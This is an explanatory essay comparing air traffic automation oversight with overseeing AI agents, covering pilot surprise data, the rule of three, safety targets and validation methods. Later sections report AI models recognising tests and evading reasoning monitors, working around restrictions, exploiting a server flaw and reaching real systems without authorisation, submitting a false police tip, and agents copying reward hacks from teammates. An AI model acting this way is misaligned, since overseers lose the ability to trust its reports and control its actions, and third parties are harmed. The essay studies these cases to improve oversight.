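Researchers can estimate the difference by comparing the first unexpected event a participant meets with later ones. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) did this in *Predicting the Unpredictable* by pooling 26 studies of pilots, nearly all in simulators. Nobody had warned the pilots about the events, which were all clearly detectable and included warning lights, aircraft on the runway and faulty instructions from controllers.

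| Where the event occurred | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% | 29% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Surprise made no difference when the problem was inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots have learned from real flying to expect instrument problems, so the first one in the simulator surprised them less. Many of the studies used a single pilot, and a crew of two might miss less.

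*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), by the same team, found the same gap for events outside the window, but it adds little support because the two papers probably share most of their studies. Hooey and colleagues also found that pilots missed more events inside the cockpit than outside (39% against 29%), while the second paper found that they missed far more outside (55%, against 19% inside). Pooled figures like these depend heavily on which studies are included, so the direction of the surprise effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

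Surprise also affects how people respond once they have noticed a problem. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams gave eighteen airline pilots emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots then followed the recommended steps significantly less well when a stall surprised them than when they expected one. A company that always rehearses the same database failure could therefore underestimate its recovery time.

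How often automation fails may even change which design looks better. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025), 192 people managed simulated air traffic, and the automation failed only once for each person. Some used software that highlighted possible conflicts for them to resolve, while others used software that resolved conflicts itself. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting software.

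In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared similar designs with 204 students, but in this experiment the software failed on six of 30 conflicts in an hour and a half. This time, students with the highlighting software were faster to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because the main result of the first is about misses and that of the second is about speed. Something other than the frequency of failures may also explain the difference. Still, a company choosing between two designs should be wary of a trial in which the software fails on a fifth of cases.

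When the automation fails only once per person, each participant provides one observation, so a precise estimate of the miss rate requires many participants. If 10 of 20 people miss a surprise failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way would take nearly 400 people, and few trials can recruit that many working controllers.

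Researchers sometimes use a computer model instead. Wickens and colleagues used one that simulates a pilot's gaze, which shifts twice a second and goes most often to places where things change or matter. If the gaze does not reach an event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts the event as missed. The model's predictions for six conditions were within about 15 percentage points of the pooled data, with a correlation of 0.72. With only six conditions, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. The model also predicted that pilots who were responsible for their own separation would miss 62% of surprising events outside the window. That prediction is a good reason to run a trial of the arrangement, but it cannot replace the trial.

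### The rule of three

Even a perfectly realistic trial can reveal only failures that are common enough to occur in it. If none occur, the 3/n rule of thumb from the invoice example, known as the rule of three, gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible. To see where it comes from, suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

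n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such trials would have no failures, which is why the rule gives 95% confidence. The formula also works with n as the number of hours.

The 2010 simulation covered 96 sector-hours. If no aircraft had lost separation, the simulation would have shown only that losses occurred less than about once in 32 sector-hours. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sector-hours without a loss. NASA simulated 24 sector-hours each afternoon, so it would have needed 1,250 afternoons, or about five years of weekdays. A single loss of separation in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 sector-hours.

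The formula also applies to people. All eighteen 747 pilots handled the familiar emergencies correctly, but that record is consistent with up to about 15% of such pilots getting them wrong. (With so few trials, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.)

If an AI agent completed 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, that would rule out a serious failure rate above 0.3%. A company that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day could still have 30 serious failures a day.

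Even this assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are 50 kinds of invoice, each repeated 20 times, and the agent handles all invoices of one kind the same way. The company has then effectively run 50 trials, and 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Hours of air traffic also differ in risk. In the 2010 simulation, 62% of the losses of separation happened in parts of two sectors with traffic to and from the St Louis and Louisville airports. A thousand hours without a loss of separation in a quiet sector would have provided little evidence about the risk in those areas.

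### Aviation's safety targets

Aviation's formal safety targets are far too strict for a trial to verify directly. Under FAA guidance for certifying airliners, a system failure that would cause a crash should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For en route collisions, ICAO has used a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each dimension of separation, such as height.

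A sector with 24 aircraft, about the average in the 2010 simulation, accumulates 24 flight hours every hour. At that rate, the whole simulation covered about 2,300 flight hours. Showing directly that a system meets ICAO's limit would take 600 million flight hours without a fatal accident, or about 260,000 simulations of that size.

One way around this is to measure a more common event that sometimes leads to a collision. The National Research Council recommended developing models that predict the likelihood of collisions from the frequency of near misses and losses of separation. If, for illustration, one loss of separation in 10,000 ended in a fatal accident, ICAO's limit would allow one loss every 20,000 flight hours. Confirming that rate would take 60,000 flight hours without a loss of separation, or about 100 of NASA's afternoons.

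This is a huge reduction, but the conclusion now depends on the assumed ratio, which in turn depends on how serious the losses are. In 8 of the 42 losses in 2010, for example, the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart, just under the required 5. AI developers have neither an agreed target of this kind nor a known ratio between an agent's minor mistakes and its disasters.

### How aviation fills the gap

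Because no single trial can provide enough evidence, aviation combines several methods. One is fast-time simulation, in which a computer can simulate 30,000 sector-hours without taking five years. *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM* reports that researchers tested Erzberger's conflict resolution software this way across a range of traffic loads and several en route centres. These simulations provide no evidence about the human overseer because they don't include one.

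A trial can miss a software fault even after a very large number of simulated hours. The National Research Council explained in 1998 that testers of many physical devices can check two similar conditions and assume that the device will also work in between. They cannot assume this about software, because a slightly different input can lead to a completely different result.

Fault analysis starts from a serious failure and works backwards to its possible causes. In the Council's radar example, controllers lose the radar picture if the antennas, computers or displays fail, or if they stop paying attention. The computers fail only if the main computer and its backup are both down. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down at any moment. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at once is 1 in a million. Analysts can therefore estimate a very small probability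 by testing parts that fail fairly often.

The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a power failure that takes out both computers, the risk becomes about 11 times as high. The Council warned that people are especially hard to include in such calculations. For instance, a trainee may notice a senior controller's mistake but hesitate to question it, so the two are not independent checks. The Council advised "extreme caution" with the final numbers but valued the analysis for showing where safeguards were missing.

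Engineers can also run new software alongside the old. Both systems receive live radar data, but controllers use only the old one while engineers examine every case where the two systems' outputs differ. This tests the new software on real traffic at little risk. It cannot show how controllers will behave once they rely on the new software. It also cannot show whether the new software's solutions would have worked, because the aircraft never fly them.

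Incident reports show what goes wrong in real use. US pilots and controllers can report problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Council cited analyses of these reports that linked monitoring failures to excessive trust in automation. The reports are good evidence that a problem exists but poor evidence of how often it occurs, because people do not report uneventful flights and may not report every mistake.

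The last method is to introduce the software gradually. The Council wanted this to include training, attention to differences between facilities, close monitoring and a way to respond quickly to problems. It noted that most software bugs are discovered only when the software fails in real situations. Evidence also accumulates quickly in real use. A centre that keeps 30 sectors open for 16 hours a day would reach 30,000 sector-hours in about nine weeks.

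AI developers use versions of most of these methods.

| Method in aviation | Use by AI developers |
|---|---|
| Fast-time simulation | Widespread, as automated tests in which agents work through large numbers of simulated tasks |
| Fault analysis | Partial. Developers describe how their safeguards could fail but rarely calculate a probability |
| Running new software beside the old | Possible for many tasks, by giving a new version the same work and not using its output |
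| Incident reporting | Partial. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, but no confidential system has the standing of aviation's |
| Gradual introduction | Common, through use by a developer's own staff and selected customers before general release |

Gradual introduction works particularly well where an agent handles many tasks. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and gives 1% of them to a new version. In three days, it would have the 30,000 tasks it needs to check for a failure rate of one in 10,000. But someone has to be able to recognise failures when they occur. If a wrong invoice is discovered only when a customer complains a month later, three days without complaints show very little about the failure rate.

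### When models change or recognise a test

AI developers often replace their models within months, which limits how much evidence anyone can collect about one version. Suppose a company gives an agent 500 tasks a week and the developer replaces the model after 26 weeks. A perfect record over those 13,000 tasks would rule out a failure rate above about one in 4,300. The company would then have to decide how much of that record applies to the new model.

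Air traffic software changes too. After the 2010 simulation, NASA improved its software and procedures and began testing them again with the same scenarios. Reusing the scenarios makes the comparison fair, but improvements designed around known failures may work less well in new traffic. Engineers who change ordinary software can also see which lines they changed and focus their tests there, while a newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody can list. A company should therefore rerun its old tests on each version and add new ones. Evidence about backups, access limits and stop procedures applies better to later versions, as long as the new model does not find ways around them.

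Models can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report from November 2026, describes more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Aircraft separation software calculates the same turn from the same positions, speeds and routes whether the aircraft are real or simulated, although the people in an air traffic trial know that they are in one.

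If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 100 of 1,000 clean tests would then be informative, and they would rule out only failure rates above 3%, whereas 1,000 informative tests would rule out rates above 0.3%. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But developers cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicion, since Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so.

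Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from copies of real work, with real file names, irrelevant details and unfinished edits. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks in real use. If it takes forbidden shortcuts in one task in 500 in real use but never in 5,000 tests, the tests are not measuring how it behaves in real use.

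### Planted faults as a test of the overseer

Planted faults avoid part of this problem because they test reviewers during real work. They show what share of planted faults reviewers catch, which a company can use to estimate how many of the agent's own faults got through. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted faults and find 12 real ones in the same period. If real faults are equally easy to spot, there were about 20, and about 8 got through.

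That condition is hard to meet. People tend to plant faults they can think of, while an agent may make mistakes nobody has imagined. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real faults, then finding 12 means there were about 30, and about 18 got through. The company can make the estimate more realistic by planting copies of faults that earlier versions of the agent made, especially ones reviewers missed.

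Measuring the catch rate takes many faults. Catching 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to between 50% and 70%. At the earlier rate of one planted fault in 50 changes, 100 planted faults require 5,000 changes. A programmer who reviews 20 changes a day would need about a year, so the company should normally combine results from several reviewers. A team of ten would need about five weeks, although the result would describe the team and not any one member.

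Planting faults more often would speed this up but would also change what reviewers expect. Pilots missed fewer events outside the window once they had encountered one, and reviewers who know about planted faults will probably become more alert too. That helps everyday safety, but it means the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If a company plants faults for a month, finds that reviewers catch 80% and then stops, it should not assume that they will keep catching 80%.

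To learn how reviewers perform when they aren't expecting a fault, the company can use only the first planted fault each person meets. It could plant one fault for each of 40 programmers without saying when. If 24 caught theirs, the true detection rate would plausibly be between 43% and 75%. The company can take this measurement only once, because programmers talk to each other. Telling them beforehand that such tests are possible would be fairer, though it would remove some of the surprise.

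The faults also need to vary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* notes that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures can become highly practised at responding to them. A reviewer who has seen five planted rounding errors will check the rounding but may still miss that the agent charged tax to an exempt customer.

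## Where the comparison fails: open-ended tasks and outcomes that are hard to check

Planting faults, counting failures and timing recoveries all require a way to recognise a failure. In the air traffic research, the simulator logged every loss of separation. Many jobs that companies give to AI agents have no equivalent log of failures. Gaube and colleagues note that an overseer's success at detecting errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are.

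Keeping aircraft apart has five properties that make it possible to oversee software doing the job:

- A few measured quantities describe the situation.
- The software can take only a few kinds of action.
- Failure has a numerical definition.
- The outcome is clear within minutes, from radar that the software does not control.
- Other layers of protection work separately from the software.

Some of the work that AI agents do shares most of these properties, and some shares almost none.

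### Situations and actions

Software mainly needs each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and route to predict a conflict. It can resolve the conflict by turning an aircraft or changing its altitude or speed. NASA could therefore set a limit for each kind of change in the 2010 simulation. Those limits were sometimes based on the wrong measure, but every solution fell either inside or outside them.

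Nobody can write such a complete list for an agent with a web browser. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of these cases were "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

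One case shows why such actions are hard to rule out in advance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. A programmer might reasonably do all of this to test their own server. It was wrong here because the server belonged to someone else, and a limit on types of command would not distinguish the two cases.

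The false tip was a different kind of failure. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model came across a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting. Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content. If so, the failure happened because nobody had foreseen the need for a restriction, not because the model worked around one.

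A list of permitted websites would be safer than a list of forbidden acts, but it would make some agents much less useful. For example, an agent that looks for new suppliers has to visit sites that nobody has listed.

Even a precise goal does not limit the ways of reaching it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Success was as easy to define as a 5-mile separation between aircraft, since the model either retrieved the data or did not. But the testers had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

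The description of the situation given to a model can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A flight plan can be wrong too, but radar soon shows that the aircraft is somewhere else. A model has no similar instrument for telling a real company from a simulated one, so it has to rely on clues.

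### Recognising failure, and how long it takes

Aircraft lose separation when they come closer than a fixed distance, but no similar threshold defines when an agent's work becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes how the company spent about a month investigating users' complaints that its coding agent had got worse, and traced them to three separate changes. One altered how much the model reasoned by default, another discarded some of its earlier reasoning, and a third added an instruction to be less wordy.

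A user may not even be able to tell what kind of failure has occurred. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses recent claims that Claude silently sabotages people's machine learning projects. The suspicion has some history, since Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, hidden safeguards that made it less effective at such work, then dropped them after criticism. Anthropic also says that it limited the research skills of Fable 5.2 during training. A disappointing result could therefore come from sabotage, limited skill or an ordinary mistake. Asking the model does not settle which it was because, as Breunig points out, a model's apology is not evidence.

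An air traffic controller learns within minutes whether a turn has worked, but Anthropic didn't discover the false police tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police in early October. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the police website had marked it as spam long before Anthropic found it, and never forwarded it.

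One of the hacking incidents, from January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff came across it in August while preparing transcripts for outside evaluators. Anthropic then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This process turned up no other incidents as severe.

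Anthropic had records of what its models did, as an air traffic centre has recordings of its radar, but failures are harder to find in the models' transcripts. A short program can search radar data for aircraft less than 5 miles apart, whereas someone has to read a transcript and judge whether the model should have done what it did. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 working years to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic had little choice but to give the job to a model, which may share some of the blind spots of the models it was checking.

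Once a company has defined a failure, it can respond much faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case from the October report in tests. That is encouraging, but the next unintended action may look different. Anthropic also decided to switch off live internet access for all internal evaluations, which is more dependable because nobody has to predict what a model will do.

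### Whether several agents are several safeguards

Layers of protection multiply safety only if they fail for different reasons. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board airliners, comes close to this because it works independently of the controller. But TCAS and the controller's display both get an aircraft's height from its transponder, a radio device on board. If the transponder stops replying, both lose that information.

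NASA's 2010 design had a larger weakness of this kind. The tactical program was supposed to catch what the strategic software had not solved, but both relied on the same program to detect conflicts. When that program detected a climbing aircraft late, the tactical program was late too. Homola and colleagues note that the later a conflict appeared, the more extreme the turn had to be.

Companies often add agents as a safeguard, for instance by having several work on a problem and compare results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when such agents can see each other's work. The experiments used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating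 if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

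Seeing a cheat had a much larger effect. The table compares agents that differed in what they or their predecessors had seen.

| What agents saw | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | The accepted cheat without the note | 96% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% | A new problem, with no cheat earlier | 32% |
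| A new problem, with notes by an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | The same, with notes by an agent that had not | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

These figures undermine the usual argument for adding agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it saw no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it saw one. Two such agents, if independent, would both cheat on fewer than 1% of problems. If the second agent can see the first one's accepted work, both will cheat on nearly 8% of problems, almost ten times as many. Even agents that cannot see each other are not fully independent, because both face the same faulty test.

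The results also suggest that approval fatigue can do further harm, because a person who approves bad work without reading it may be giving other agents an example to follow.

Some of Vaid's evidence is encouraging for teams of agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Evidently, a separate agent assigned to check the work can be a good safeguard. Cheating still spread after rejection, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, and the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw. But at the same error rate, the reviewer would probably have caught all 59 of the new cheats too.

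Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the system had not labeled the cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The habit of cheating also faded easily. It barely carried over when a fresh agent received only written notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

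About four fifths of Vaid's agents were a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates don't predict how much cheating a typical company will see. The situation is still realistic in one important respect, because these agents, like the models in Anthropic's report, could not complete the task within the rules, and many found a way around them instead of stopping.

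A company that wants separate safeguards should keep agents from seeing each other's answers until each has finished. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A check that involves no AI model, such as comparing the invoice agent's totals with the company's bank statements, would also help.

### What an overseer can check in four kinds of work

The table compares an aircraft conflict with three kinds of work an AI agent might do. The last kind has two rows because a research report and the decision based on it raise different problems.

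| Task | What the overseer can check | How soon | Cost of checking | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft conflict | Whether the aircraft stayed far enough apart | Minutes | Very little, since the radar is already running | Whether the turn was necessary, and whether it delayed the flight more than it had to |
| Code change with tests | Whether the tests pass | Seconds to minutes | Little to run the tests, but hours to write good ones | Anything the tests don't cover, and mistakes in the tests |
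| Machine-checked proof | Whether every step follows from the definitions and axioms | Usually seconds to hours | Little computing, plus an expert's time to read the statement | Whether the statement means what people think it means |
| Research report | Whether sources support the claims | Hours to days | Several minutes per claim | Missing evidence and poor judgement |
| Business decision | The figures and reasoning now, the results later | Months or years | High, and sometimes no check is possible | What would have happened otherwise |

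A passed test shows only that the code and the test agree. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because a program that passed every test was almost certainly written by cheating. Ordinary tests are much more useful but have the same limitation. If the invoice agent's tests contain last year's tax rate, a correct program will fail them.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its core accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof or how strange the reasoning looks. Anyone can rerun the check or confirm the result with checkers written by separate teams. A check of a flight plan is less conclusive, because wind or a pilot's mistake can still change where the aircraft goes.

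The overseer still has to check what the proof proves. Suppose the invoice agent proves that no customer's balance can fall below zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If the agent has defined balances as natural numbers, the theorem is true however badly the program handles refunds, so even a valid proof tells the company nothing about its invoices. But the overseer needs to examine only the statement, the definitions and the axioms, which are often far shorter than the proof.

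Suppose a research report contains 200 claims, each with a source, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check one. Checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. Checking a random 30 takes two and a half hours, but even if all 30 are correct, as many as 17 of the 200 could plausibly be wrong. The links alone are poor evidence that the claims are correct. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) ran small, informal tests over two days and found that most of the time Claude had not read the web page it was supposed to have read. Some sites had refused its requests, and Anthropic's blocklist had stopped others.

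A report can also mislead when all 200 claims are correct, because it may leave out opposing evidence. The reviewer can discover this only by searching for evidence independently, which means redoing part of the agent's job.

Suppose an agent recommends a price rise to a company whose profit normally varies by about 5% from month to month. If the price rise lowers profit by 2%, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about eight years of data on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. By then, competitors, costs and products would all have changed, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects from that of the price rise.

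### Why the task matters more than the technology

Air traffic is less bounded than the list of five properties suggests. Climbing and descending aircraft accounted for 63% of the conflicts detected late in 2010, and for 79% in one Kansas City sector. Their eventual positions were easy to measure but hard to predict.

Some of the counting also required judgement. Homola and colleagues counted a conflict only if the prediction lasted more than 12 seconds, and they counted the same pair of aircraft twice if more than 90 seconds separated two predictions. They also spent a lot of time trying to work out which of the controllers' instructions were for scheduling, and concluded that they had probably misclassified a few. Although the simulator recorded every instruction, the reason for an instruction was harder to establish than its effect.

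How easily an overseer can check a decision depends mainly on the task, whether a person, an algorithm or an AI model makes it. If an AI model replaced NASA's algorithm in choosing the turns, radar would still show within minutes whether the aircraft had stayed apart. If a human consultant recommended the price rise instead of an agent, the company would still need years to find out whether it was a mistake. An overseer could be nearly certain that an AI model's proof was correct and quite unsure about a market report from the same model.

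Unlike NASA's algorithm, an AI agent may work around its limits, copy a cheat from another program or behave differently because it recognises a test. These are good reasons for stricter limits on AI agents, but they matter much less where an independent check can catch the result.

A company can sometimes change the task so that its outcome is easier to check. If it is considering a price rise, for example, it could show the new price to a random half of its website's visitors. It would need about 13,500 visitors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who buy from 10% to 9%, and a busy site might get that many in a few days. The trial would measure immediate sales but not whether customers come back next year. A company considering a merger can't run a trial like this.

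### How the lessons change when nobody can check the outcome

Some lessons from air traffic matter even more for open-ended tasks. One is to set limits beforehand, because they work even if nobody ever notices the mistake. An agent that could not submit forms could not have sent the false police tip, whereas a 30-minute delay for someone to cancel it would not have helped, since the mistake took 72 days to find. The warning about confidence also matters more. Controllers and programmers judged their own performance poorly even in experiments where researchers could measure the results. An overseer of business decisions may go years without a result that corrects a mistaken impression, and so lacks some of the knowledge that would make it fair to hold them responsible.

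The case for keeping people involved is weaker when outcomes are hard to check. Making decisions themselves probably still helps people understand a situation, but practice improves judgement mainly when they find out how they did, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did after their first three tasks. Someone who reviews market reports for a year without finding out which were wrong learns much less from the experience. A company can provide some of this feedback by planting faults, such as a wrong figure or a false citation. Bad judgements are harder to plant because competent reviewers may disagree about whether they are bad.

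Methods that rely on counting failures are unreliable when reviewers can't recognise most of the failures. If reviewers would recognise only one bad recommendation in 20, then 1,000 recommendations without a known failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and if they would recognise none, the record rules out nothing. A company also can't work out how many harmful decisions an automated monitor misses if it doesn't know which decisions were harmful, or whether an overseer has time to recover if it doesn't know when the harm began. It can still measure parts of the work, such as how often an agent misquotes a source, but it should not treat that figure as the failure rate of the agent's advice.
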